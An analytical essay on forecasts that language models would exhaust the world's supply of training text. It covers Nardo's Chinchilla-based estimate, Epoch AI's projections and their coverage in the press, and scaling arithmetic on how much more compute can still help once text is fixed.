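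In mid-2022, though, the estimate made a shortage of text look immediate. DeepMind had calculated that the best use of PaLM's compute was to train a model on 3 trillion tokens. If only 3.2 trillion tokens existed, making the best use of the compute Google had already used for PaLM would take nearly all of them.

### Nardo's forecast

Nardo wrote the forecast during a six-hour paid work trial for Epoch AI. It starts from a database of language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, 45 of which had figures for both parameters (N) and training tokens (D). With T as the number of years since 1 January 2018, and V as the base-10 logarithm of N × D, straight-line fits gave:

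V = 0.834T + 18.4

log N = 0.479T + 8.67

log D = 0.356T + 9.88

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so V follows compute. A slope of 0.834 means that N × D grew 6.8-fold a year.

Nardo then asked how N and D would have grown if developers had spent the same compute according to each of the two scaling rules. For DeepMind's rule, the formula for the best number of tokens comes from the parametric fit:

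log D = 0.54V − 0.123

Substituting the trend for V gives

log D = 0.54 × (0.834T + 18.4) − 0.123 = 0.450T + 9.813

The same substitution works for parameters and for Kaplan's rule. Turned back into yearly growth, the slopes are:

| | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| What developers did | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| Kaplan's rule | 4.1× | 1.7× |
| DeepMind's rule | 2.4× | 2.8× |

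Developers had followed neither rule, increasing their text faster than Kaplan and colleagues advised. This surprised Nardo, since Kaplan's rule was the accepted one. The growth seems slightly at odds with the convention of training on 300 billion tokens, but the fit covers models of all sizes, and its trend line rises from under 8 billion tokens in 2018 to about 350 billion in August 2022. Much of the growth may therefore be a rise toward the convention from the smaller amounts of text used for smaller and earlier models.

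Nardo expected developers to switch to DeepMind's rule after April 2022. Nardo also gave a good reason why the older rule had lasted two years, which is that developers who follow a mistaken scaling law are less likely to do the training runs that would show it is wrong.

The last step is to find when D reaches 3.2 trillion, whose logarithm is 12.505. On the existing trend:

0.356T + 9.88 = 12.505, so T = 7.37, or May 2025

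Under DeepMind's rule:

0.450T + 9.813 = 12.505, so T = 5.98, or December 2023

(Nardo has 5.99, from slightly different rounding.) DeepMind's rule brought the date forward by about 17 months.

Small errors in the inputs make the predicted month less reliable. The fits for N and D add up to an intercept of 18.55, but the equation for V has 18.4. Nardo also gives PaLM 585 billion training tokens, while DeepMind gives 768 billion, probably because the database counts words and a token is about three-quarters of a word. If so, the trend understates the tokens in use, and correcting it would make both dates two to four months earlier.

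Another problem is the parametric fit. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla scaling* that DeepMind had estimated the fit's constants badly, and noted that nostalgebraist's post had relied on them. Nardo's forecast used the same constants. The next table shows how the equation's solution changes when one input is changed at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Date when D reaches the stock |
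|---|---|
| None | December 2023 |
| Intercept of 18.55 | October 2023 |
| 20 tokens per parameter instead of the parametric fit | May 2024 |
| Corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues | June 2024 |
| Compute doubles every 9.9 months from September 2022 | August 2025 |
| Stock of 32 trillion tokens | March 2026 |
| Stock of 320 trillion tokens | June 2028 |

The choice of scaling constants moves the date by about six months. Even a stock of text a hundred times larger would delay it by only four and a half years, provided compute keeps growing at Nardo's rate. The best thing about the argument is that Nostalgebraist's figure could be badly wrong, as it was, and the need for text would still overtake the stock within the decade.

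The forecast also describes a typical language model, not the largest one. For September 2022, the line for DeepMind's rule gives about 860 billion tokens, but Chinchilla had already trained on 1.4 trillion. By Nardo's formula, the optimal number of tokens reaches 3.2 trillion at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly two and a half times Gopher's. PaLM had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By that formula, the developer with the most compute had therefore reached the shortage by April 2022, when Google released PaLM, rather than in December 2023.

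Bloggers kept making the argument with larger numbers after training sets passed 3.2 trillion tokens. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) considers a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months. At 60 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 260 trillion tokens. The post puts the best ratio at high compute between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter, which by 6ND means about 150 to 480 trillion tokens. It also suggests that loss may depend less on the exact ratio in larger runs, so a developer could use somewhat less text than the ideal amount without much harm.

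### What happens once text is scarce

In Nardo's forecast, once D reaches the stock it stays at 3.2 trillion and all further growth in compute goes into parameters, which then grow 6.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Nardo did not forecast that progress would stop at that point. Although the Chinchilla rule favoured smaller models, it would lead to faster growth in model size once the text had run out.

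DeepMind's parametric fit gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would hurt performance. When text first becomes the limit, Nardo's version of the rule gives a model of about 76 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.888. The table compares what more compute would achieve if the amount of text stayed fixed and if it grew as the rule requires.

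| Compute | Loss with text fixed at 3.2 trillion tokens | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 1.888 | 1.888 |
| 10 times more | 1.843 | 1.830 |
| 100 times more | 1.823 | 1.789 |
| 1,000 times more | 1.813 | 1.760 |

The first tenfold increase in compute still brings about three-quarters of the improvement it would have brought with unlimited text. The next brings about half, and the one after that about a third. An infinitely large model would reach a loss of 1.805. These figures are extrapolated from a faulty fit, but that fit makes text look more important than the corrected one does, so if anything they overstate the effect of a text limit. They suggest that a limit would have slowed improvement gradually, over several years of growth in compute.

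The sharp limit is itself a simplification, as Nardo acknowledged. The forecast treats the first 3.2 trillion tokens as free and any more as unobtainable at any price. In practice a developer can buy text, digitise it or pay people to write it, and each further token probably costs more than the last. Nardo proposed replacing the compute budget with a money budget that covers both training and data:

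cost of training(N, D) + cost of data(D) = budget

A developer who minimises loss under this constraint will choose a larger model and less text than the compute-optimal split, and will shift further from that split as text becomes more expensive. The size of the shift depends on how steeply the price rises. Nardo planned another report on the cost and quantity of text from each kind of source.

### Who would gain from a shortage

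Nardo drew eight inferences from the Chinchilla results and ranked them by confidence. The highest-ranked was that text would run out earlier, and the next two were about who and what would benefit.

Nardo predicted relatively faster progress on tasks with plentiful data. For example, the MMLU exam benchmark includes elementary mathematics and high-school biology. A developer can generate endless exercises in the first subject but not the second, so Nardo expected mathematics to improve sooner. Nardo also worried that AI might learn to do research on making AI more capable well before it learned to do research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), because the literature on capabilities is many times larger.

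The idea is plausible, but it goes beyond DeepMind's evidence. The scaling formula predicts average loss over a mixture of text, not performance on single subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios), so more text in general did not help with mathematics there. This does not refute Nardo, whose point was about generated exercises, which DeepMind had not added.

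The other claim was that if public text ran out by 2024, companies with large stores of private messages and documents could keep scaling while others could not. Nardo named Facebook, Google and Apple as likely winners, and OpenAI, DeepMind and the open-source group EleutherAI as likely losers. Governments willing to seize their citizens' data would also benefit, and Nardo expected China to gain on the European Union. More hopefully, only about a dozen organisations held private text on that scale, and such a small group, whose members know one another, might find it easier to agree on rules for AI.

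A commenter called ESRogs objected that DeepMind did not belong among the losers because Google owned it, though another commenter noted that the two were sister companies under Alphabet. Nardo answered that little information seemed to pass between them, and gave PaLM as an example. By DeepMind's formula, Google could have reached PaLM's predicted loss with 45 billion parameters, 1.75 trillion tokens and a quarter of the compute. Nardo estimated that Google wasted $9 million of a $12 million training run, and attributed this to DeepMind not having shared its results in time. The argument about private data mostly leaves out the harder question of whether Google could lawfully have trained on its users' private text.

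### Sooner or later?

Much of forecasters' interest in Chinchilla concerned timelines, or estimates of when AI will match or transform human work. Nardo found reasons for both earlier and later estimates.

The PaLM example is a reason to expect faster progress, because developers could immediately get better models from compute they already had, but that gain comes only once. DeepMind's formula also predicts a higher loss than Kaplan's for most combinations of model size and amount of text, including very large ones, which suggests slower progress in the long run. Nardo put little weight on this because Kaplan's formula lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible for real language. The formula must therefore become wrong at some scale, so its forecasts for huge models were never a fair standard for comparison.

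Another approach compares AI with biology. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra forecast when models would have as many parameters as the human brain has synapses. DeepMind's rule makes parameters grow more slowly, which delays that date. A forecaster could instead ask when a model will have processed as much data as a person or the whole human lineage, and DeepMind's rule brings those dates forward. Nardo's inputs for a person (100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens a word) come to 3.65 billion tokens, although the post mistakenly gives about 5 million. The same daily rate over two million years of evolution gives 146 trillion. Neither figure works well as a target, because GPT-3 had already processed about 80 times the first, and the second is 46 times the stock of text that Nardo assumed.

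The figure for a person is more useful as a measure of how inefficiently models learn. Chinchilla processed nearly 400 times as many tokens as Nardo's 50-year-old. Nardo saw this as a reason to expect faster progress, because people learn from much less text, so better algorithms must be possible. The comparison gave no similar reason to hope that models could need fewer parameters, because the brain has far more connections than any model then had parameters.

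Nardo was less confident in this inference than in the other seven, and it drew the most criticism. Jacob Cannell, whose comment received the most votes, accepted the comparison with the brain but thought it showed that the existing approach to language models used data far too inefficiently ever to reach general intelligence. Felix Hofstätter thought that depending on new ideas could just as well delay progress, since their arrival is harder to predict than growth in compute.

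Nardo replied with an analogy. If a friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in good time and you then learn that her shoelaces are untied, you should now expect her to finish faster, because she can tie them. A commenter called Paradiddle pointed out that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, and research programmes can stall for a long time. I think Paradiddle had the stronger argument.

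 The analogy shows that improvement is possible but gives no help with when it will come.

ESRogs suggested another way around the limit, having models write the extra text. Training a model on its own unfiltered output would add little, so ESRogs proposed an evaluation step that keeps only the good results. ESRogs compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, where the rules of the game determine who won. Programs can check arithmetic and computer code in a similar way, but they cannot as easily check whether a paragraph of history is true. ESRogs expected much of the work to be designing the generation and evaluation steps.

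## The first formal forecast of when text would run out

In October 2022, a month after Nardo's post, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI replaced the single estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens with a set of explicit models. They projected how much text the largest training datasets would contain each year and how much text would exist, then looked for the year when the two curves cross. Most of their inputs were ranges, so their answer is a range of dates. They made separate forecasts for high-quality text and for text of all kinds, and these were between eight and sixteen years apart.

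The forecast measured text in words instead of tokens (a trillion tokens of English is about 750 billion words), and it counted each passage once, no matter how many times a model trains on it.

### Two projections of demand

One projection extrapolates the past growth of training datasets. Two of the researchers, Villalobos and Ho, had collected the dataset sizes of over 200 notable AI models, 79 of them language models, in *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022). Language datasets had grown about ten-million-fold between 1990 and 2022. The forecast puts their doubling time at 15.8 months, with a 90% interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months, or about 70% growth a year. Growth seemed faster since 2014, but Villalobos and Ho thought they had too few models to be sure.

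Extending this trend assumes that developers will always have enough compute to train on the extra text. Villalobos and colleagues thought this extrapolation was likely to be misleading, because compute had grown abnormally fast in the previous decade. For their other projection, they therefore took a forecast of the compute used in the largest training run of each future year and used DeepMind's square-root rule to calculate how much text that run would need.

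The compute forecast came from earlier work by Epoch AI. Its researchers assumed that training compute, then doubling every six months, would gradually return to its older pace of doubling about every 20 months, roughly the rate of Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips). They considered scenarios in which the fast growth could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, and gave the shortest a weight of 75%. The table shows the growth implied by their central estimates.

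| Period | Compute doubles every | Text needed doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 2030 to 2040 | 9.6 months | 19 months |
| 2040 to 2050 | 12.7 months | 25 months |

In the compute projection, the amount of text needed grows faster than the historical trend until about 2030, and more slowly after that. In both projections, a dataset cannot be larger than the stock of text, so once it reaches that size, it grows only as fast as people write new text.

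### Counting all the text

Nobody had directly counted the world's text, so Villalobos and colleagues built and combined five rough models of its size. All text stocks here are in trillions of words.

| Model | What it counts | Stock in 2022 | 90% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | New text in the archive's monthly snapshots | 96 | 45 to 284 | 17% |
| Indexed websites | Tens of billions of pages, at 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 | 52 to 6,530 | not estimated |
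| Popular platforms | YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 | 121 to 1,460 | 8% |
| Internet users | Everyone online, at 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 | 8% |
| Recorded speech | Everything people say or write that passes through a digital device | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 | 5% |
| Combined | | 741 | 69 to 71,300 | 7% |

The inputs are often little better than guesses. For the platforms model, the researchers assumed that YouTube, Twitter and blogs make up between 5% and 40% of the internet, which alone allows an eightfold range. The largest of the five estimates is about 1,500 times the smallest.

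Part of this spread exists because the models measure different things. Villalobos and colleagues said they least trusted the two theoretical models behind the high end, and they explained the range by who could obtain the text. They thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort lasting years, with practices such as recording everyone's phone calls and text messages. The bottom of the range is the relevant part for forecasting what one developer can train on.

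Growth in the stock of text depends mainly on how many people are online. The researchers combined United Nations population forecasts with an S-shaped curve for internet access, and assumed that the average user would keep writing the same amount. This model fitted the history of posts on Reddit better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. In the model, the stock grows by about 7% a year at first, slowing to 1% by 2100 as fewer people remain offline.

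In a summary on Epoch AI's website, the researchers describe the stock as English text. But their models include internet users and web pages worldwide, so the amount of English text must be smaller than they estimate.

### What counted as high quality

The paper calls the total stock "low-quality" text, although it includes everything. High-quality text is the part that has passed some test of usefulness, such as scientific papers checked by reviewers and editors, Wikipedia articles that volunteers have let stand, and web pages whose links many Reddit users have upvoted. Villalobos and colleagues had little evidence on how useful such text is compared with ordinary text, so they deferred to the developers of large models, who preferred it. They looked at what those developers had put into three datasets: the Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the dataset for Google's PaLM.

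About half of each dataset was web pages and other text written by internet users. Books made up 15% to 20%, scientific papers 10% to 20%, and code and news less than 10% each. The researchers then estimated how much text existed in three of these categories.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 21 to 65 terabytes of public GitHub repositories, about a quarter of it source code | 0.3 to 4.2 trillion |
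| Scientific papers | Up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 trillion |
| Books | 10 to 30 million e-books of about 100,000 words, averaged with an estimate from publishing rates | 0.6 to 1.8 trillion |

Together these come to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. The researchers assumed that code, papers and books would make up 30% to 50% of a large high-quality dataset, as in existing ones, and scaled the total up to 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They assumed this stock would grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, because professionals write much of it.

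At least half of the high-quality stock is an assumption. Villalobos and colleagues assumed there would be just enough good web pages to fill the usual share of the mixture, instead of counting them. At the central estimate, that share is 4.5 to 6.3 trillion words, or 5% to 7% of the text they attributed to Common Crawl.

That was a reasonable figure for 2022, since Smith and colleagues had kept very roughly 5% of their Common Crawl text when they prepared the data for MT-NLG. But the figure depends as much on the filters of the time as on the web itself. If a better filter could find good text in 20% of Common Crawl, the high-quality stock would be about 23 trillion words. Even then, datasets growing at the historical rate would reach that size less than two years after reaching 9 trillion words.

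### Where the curves cross

The researchers calculated the probability that datasets would catch up with the stock in each year. The table gives the median date, as a decimal year, and the 90% interval for each pair of curves.

| Stock | Historical trend | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| All text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

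The forecast date for high-quality text is easy to check by hand. The largest dataset in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and the central estimate of the stock is 9 trillion. Growing from 2 to 9 trillion takes 2.2 doublings, or about 34 months, which gives August 2025. That date is inside the forecast's interval but a year later than its median. Allowing for 4% annual growth in the stock adds three months, which puts the date just past the end of the interval.

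The researchers most likely counted from an earlier date. The largest language dataset in *Trends in training dataset sizes* has 1.87 trillion words and belongs to FLAN, a model Google published in September 2021. If the count starts in that month, the same calculation gives August 2024 for a stock of 9 trillion words, May 2023 for 4.6 trillion and November 2025 for 17 trillion. All three dates are within a few months of the published median and interval, while starting in October 2022 makes them about a year too late.

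This check also suggests that the interval is too narrow. With the doubling time fixed at 15.8 months, uncertainty about the stock is enough to produce the whole interval. Letting the doubling time vary between 11.2 and 20.9 months, the researchers' own range, would widen it.

FLAN is also a questionable starting point. Google built it on an early version of LaMDA, which trained on only about 6% of the text collected for it. The 1.87 trillion words are therefore probably the size of Google's whole collection. Chinchilla, from March 2022, trained on about 1 trillion words, some of them more than once. Starting from Chinchilla instead moves the crossing to the spring of 2026.

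The two projections of demand give similar dates for high-quality text, because datasets reach the size of that stock before growth in compute is expected to slow. The compute projection gives a slightly earlier date because its datasets grow slightly faster in those years. The stock of all text is so much larger that datasets take roughly another eight to sixteen years to reach it. By then, growth in the compute projection has slowed, while the historical trend still has datasets doubling every 15.8 months, so the historical trend gives the earlier date.

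This explains the order of the two dates, but perhaps not the eight years between them. Epoch AI's central estimate of compute was 10^28.67 FLOP for 2030 and 10^32.42 for 2040. At 20 tokens per parameter, those runs would need about 300 trillion and 22,000 trillion words. The central estimate of the stock grows to about 1,200 trillion words in 2030 and 2,400 trillion in 2040, so demand should overtake the stock in about 2034. The paper seems to have used a version of the projection in which compute grows more slowly. A footnote mentions scenarios in which spending on compute rises to 1% of GDP, but the projection Epoch AI published does not model spending. The median of 2040 is therefore harder to reproduce than the dates for high-quality text.

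Demand for text has since grown faster than the historical trend suggested. Epoch AI later estimated that language datasets were growing 3.7-fold a year, and the largest contain tens of trillions of words, more than the top of the 2022 range for high-quality text. Developers evidently found more usable text than Villalobos and colleagues had estimated in 2022, and in 2024 the researchers moved the date when they expected the stock to run out from 2024 to 2028.

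### What the forecasters themselves expected

Villalobos and colleagues wrote that exhausting the stock was "inevitable" if current trends continued. They estimated from the scaling laws that about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years had come from training on more data, and concluded that progress would slow if datasets stopped growing. They doubted that developers could avoid this just by using more text of lower quality, because developers might not have enough compute to process it.

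But they did not expect the trends to continue. In the summary they published in November, they said that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that people would keep producing and using data as before and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to learn from it. They wrote that the dates might "in theory" mark when data would replace compute as the main bottleneck, but the uncertainty about the model itself was very high, and the 90% intervals do not include it.

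Villalobos and colleagues gave several reasons why their forecast of demand for text might be wrong. Compute might grow more slowly than projected, or researchers might revise the scaling laws again, as they had just done. Models might also learn more from each word. There were already signs of this in models that look things up in a store of text, and in EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from far less experience than earlier programs needed. Villalobos and colleagues expected more such advances if data became scarce. Unlabelled data (ordinary text that nobody has annotated) had never been a constraint before, so researchers probably hadn't tried many of the easy ways to use less of it.

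Other reasons concern supply. Developers might learn to automatically pick out the good text in low-quality sources, or train one model on text, images and other data together. A government or large company could pay for more text, or collect it through mass surveillance. Models could write their own training text, which might make the stock "virtually infinite", though the researchers did not know how useful or expensive such text would be.

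After weighing all this, they estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI models by 2040. This estimate came from a poll of some members of Epoch's team rather than from the model. They took the geometric mean of the answers, which gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. (Answers of 10% and 40%, for example, have a geometric mean of 20% and an ordinary average of 25%.)

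The paper's statement that high-quality text would "almost surely" run out before 2027 assumes that nothing changes. The 20% estimate is consistent with that statement because it allows for everything the researchers thought might change. It also concerns growth in training compute for all kinds of AI models, which could continue for years after good text became scarce. Someone who accepted both figures would expect developers to use up the kind of text considered high-quality in 2022 within a few years, and probably to find a way around the shortage.

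### The forecast in the press

The paper gave several dates for when high-quality text would run out. The median estimate was 2024, the abstract gave "likely before 2026", and the list of main findings gave "between 2023 and 2027". Journalists most often repeated 2026.

In November 2022, Tammy Xu reported the forecast for MIT Technology Review in *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*. Xu wrote that the usual kinds of training text might run out "as early as 2026". This reversed the forecast, because 2026 was close to the latest date the researchers thought likely. Xu also noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and included Villalobos's remark that the line between high and low quality can be fuzzy. The magazine's daily newsletter, MIT Technology Review (2022), repeated the date but omitted both qualifications.

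A month later, *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil* (Ausick, 2022), published on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., quoted the paper's ranges accurately and compared them with an estimate that oil reserves would last until 2052. The comparison is misleading because text, unlike oil, is not destroyed when it is used.

Other writers picked other years. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, used the start of the range. Its article *Will We Have Enough Data?* warned of trouble "as early as this year", meaning 2023. It was also one of the more careful accounts, explaining how the researchers had compared supply with demand and including a paragraph on the large margins of error and the developments that could upset the forecast. The Atlantic used the end of the range, writing in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* that programs like ChatGPT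 would run out of high-quality reading "by 2027".

The press covered the forecast again in November 2023. The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* put 2026 in its headline but correctly reported the prediction as "before 2026", and only if current trends continued. It said the situation might not be as bad as it seemed, and described more efficient algorithms, synthetic text and deals with publishers as possible remedies. Inquirer Technology's *Experts warn AI is running out of training data* (2023) went much further than the researchers. It warned that a shortage might "severely hamper AI development worldwide" and reduce the capabilities of existing AI tools. Nothing in the paper supports that last claim, and a shortage of new text would not make a finished model worse.

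The newsletter, the DeepLearning.AI article and The Conversation did not mention the 20% estimate. One reason may be that it was in the online summary and not in the paper. It also made a poor headline, because it meant the forecasters themselves thought a serious slowdown from lack of data was unlikely over the next 18 years.

By 2024, the forecast's median date had arrived. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo cited the forecast, as given in Stanford University's annual AI Index, that high-quality text was likely to run out "sometime this year", and called the timeline worrying. In June, the Associated Press covered Epoch AI's revised, later estimate, but the headline of O'Brien's (2024) report, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, still included "as early as 2026".

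## The case that text would not stop progress

In April 2022, a blogger explaining the Chinchilla paper predicted that its results would make large language models easier to build. A model too big for one chip has to be divided among many, and dividing the work efficiently across thousands of machines is hard. Under DeepMind's rule, models could stay smaller but would need more good text, which the blogger thought would be far easier to get than an efficient way to divide the work.

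In the two years after the Chinchilla results, developers could still find much more text. Villalobos and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. That is fifty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, yet the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, fewer than MT-NLG's 530 billion. This does not show that the supply of text will last. A stronger argument against a text limit is that a developer who has run out of new text can still use extra compute to improve a model.

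### An optimum is not a requirement

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute budget and treated text as unlimited. Their rule therefore gives the best amount of text to train on when compute is the only constraint, not the minimum a model needs in order to learn.

Google's PaLM outperformed Chinchilla even though it was trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, a fourteenth of the ratio in the Chinchilla rule. Google made up for the shortage of text by training PaLM with a little over four times as much compute as Chinchilla.

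A developer with a fixed amount of text can still train a larger model on it and accept a smaller return. Arguments for a text limit often omit this option. The blog post *On AI Scaling*, for example, argues that the dataset is the only bottleneck because it determines how much compute a developer can use, but this is true only if the developer keeps to the best ratio of model size to text.

### When text has a price

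Nardo's proposal of a single budget for compute and text makes it possible to calculate how far a developer should depart from the rule. Suppose that obtaining a token costs as much as p FLOP of compute. The budget M then has to cover both training and text:

6ND + pD = M

Minimising DeepMind's formula for the loss under this constraint gives

β × B/D^β = (1 + p/(6N)) × α × A/N^α

If text is free, p is zero and this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. Otherwise, p/(6N) is the price of a token divided by the cost of the compute that processes it. If the two are equal, half the budget goes on text. In that case, with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best model is about 1.9 times larger than if text were free, and it trains on a little over a quarter as much text. The ratio falls from about 20 tokens per parameter to about 3. Nardo also expected costly text to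 lead to larger models.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, reach a different answer. Their formula allows for reusing text and adds an overfitting term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. In their example, which fixes the total budget, the best choice when text is free is a model with 5.2 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. At a price meant to represent licensed text, the best choice is 1.2 billion parameters and 6.3 billion distinct tokens. The second model has less text per parameter, as Nardo expected, but it is also smaller. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants so that the term would matter, so the example shows what could happen and is not a forecast. Which answer is right depends on how badly large models overfit when text is scarce.

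### What happens at a hard limit

Suppose, as Nardo did, that no text is obtainable beyond some limit, D_max. Once a developer reaches it, all further compute has to go into parameters:

N = C/(6 × D_max)

Ten times the compute now gives a model ten times larger, compared with about 3.2 times larger when text is free. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

L = E + B/D_max^β + A × (6 × D_max/C)^α

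Only the last term depends on compute, and it shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The loss therefore falls towards a lower limit of E + B/D_max^β, and adding compute always brings it closer to that limit.

The next table works this through for Nardo's limit of 3.2 trillion tokens. The figures are original arithmetic and come from none of the papers. They use the corrected formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

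At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer reaches the text limit when training a model with 160 billion parameters. That takes about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more compute than Google used for PaLM. The last column gives the compute needed to reach the same loss as the text-limited model if text were unlimited.

| Compute | Parameters with limited text | Tokens per parameter | Loss, limited text | Loss, free text | Equivalent compute with free text |
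|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 160 billion | 20 | 1.934 | 1.934 | 1× |
| 10× | 1.6 trillion | 2 | 1.900 | 1.895 | 6.8× |
| 100× | 16 trillion | 0.2 | 1.885 | 1.869 | 21× |
| 1,000× | 160 trillion | 0.02 | 1.878 | 1.851 | 38× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 1.873 | 1.817 | 64× |

By this formula, the first tenfold increase in compute after a developer runs out of text brings 86% of the improvement it would have brought with unlimited text, because the loss changes little near the best split of compute between model size and training text. The second tenfold increase brings 58% and the third 39%. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the first tenfold increase takes about 17 months and the first two take almost three years, so the developer would see little slowdown for the first year or so.

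The case is stronger with the corrected constants than with DeepMind's. DeepMind's constants imply that 37% of Chinchilla's avoidable loss comes from the model's limited size, while the corrected ones imply 52%. A developer can still remove this part of the loss by making the model larger.

A commenter on *On AI Scaling* gives the rule of thumb that wasted compute grows as the cube root of the departure from the best ratio of tokens to parameters. By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the ideal tokens per parameter would perform like one trained at the best ratio with about half the compute. The table shows less waste than the rule predicts at 10 times the compute, about the same at 100 times, and much more at 1,000 times.

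### Whether the formula holds for such large models

The models in the table soon become very unusual, with 2 tokens per parameter and then 0.2. Besiroglu and colleagues found that five of DeepMind's runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter fitted the formula badly. These runs belonged to a group in which some losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. They could not explain this, and left the five runs out of their main fit. The 100× row and those below it therefore rely on the formula in a range where it has already predicted losses that were too low.

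Those runs may have done badly because the models had barely started training. The runs used only around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at such a low ratio means that the models processed fewer than a billion tokens. A model with 3.2 trillion tokens wouldn't have this problem.

More recent experiments test the question directly by fixing a small amount of text and increasing the model's size. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models for several epochs on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training method, a model of 1.4 billion parameters overfit and did worse than one of 600 million, despite using more compute.

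They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorising its text. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. When they tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the loss fell steadily with size, all the way to 1.4 billion parameters, or about 0.14 distinct tokens per parameter. Their fitted curve, with N in billions, is

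L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The loss falls smoothly towards a floor, as the argument predicts, but approaches it much faster than in the table above. Each tenfold increase in model size removes about 90% of the remaining gap, compared with 55% in the corrected formula. On the fitted curve, an infinitely large model's loss would be only about 0.04 lower than that of the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

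The floor also depended on the method. Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three of these together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 they had projected for a single model of infinite size. They projected that using larger models, and more of them, would reach a loss that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match. A developer short of text can therefore do better than by putting all the extra compute into one ever larger model, as in the table.

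Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that making a model larger was a good use of compute when text was fixed. Using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model, they compared a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs with a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three. The larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower, although it had only 0.23 distinct tokens per parameter.

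DeepMind's formula adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so a shortage of text should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that the increase was greater for larger models. If the same is true at larger scales, the table understates how much a limit on text would raise the loss, especially in its lower rows.

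In Bryant and Liu's formula, any fixed amount of text has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with infinite compute. Kim and colleagues found no such turning point in their tuned runs, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both findings can be right, because Bryant and Liu's constants apply only to a particular training method, and stronger weight decay may move the turning point or remove it. All these experiments are tiny, however. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, a 16,000th of Nardo's limit, and nobody has published a comparable test with trillions of tokens.

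### What a small difference in loss is worth

The gaps between the two loss columns, 0.006 at 10 times the compute and 0.016 at 100 times, may matter more than their size suggests. By the same formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by only about 0.026, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the MMLU exam questions. Its newer training set-up explains some of that lead. The gap in the table reaches about 0.026 at 1,000 times the compute.

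Xu and colleagues saw something similar in their largest model. They added a second training task, in which the model predicted text with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by 0.03 and raised the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.2 points. The gain on SciQ, a set of science questions, was only 2.2 points, and two of the eight measures did not improve. A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability, but it is hard to predict which abilities will change.

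This supports both sides. If 0.016 is worth several points on an exam, a shortage of text does real harm to a model. But the limited model in the table also improves by 0.034 with the first tenfold increase in compute, more than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### The reply from those who expect a limit

Villalobos and colleagues accept much of this. Their 2024 forecast calls growing the model while the text stays fixed "undertraining", and estimates that it could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more compute with ample text. After that they expect a plateau. Their example has a limit of 300 trillion tokens, for which the corrected formula gives a gain of about 80-fold, so the two calculations roughly agree. The disagreement is about whether a gain of that size, given the compute it requires, counts as continued progress.

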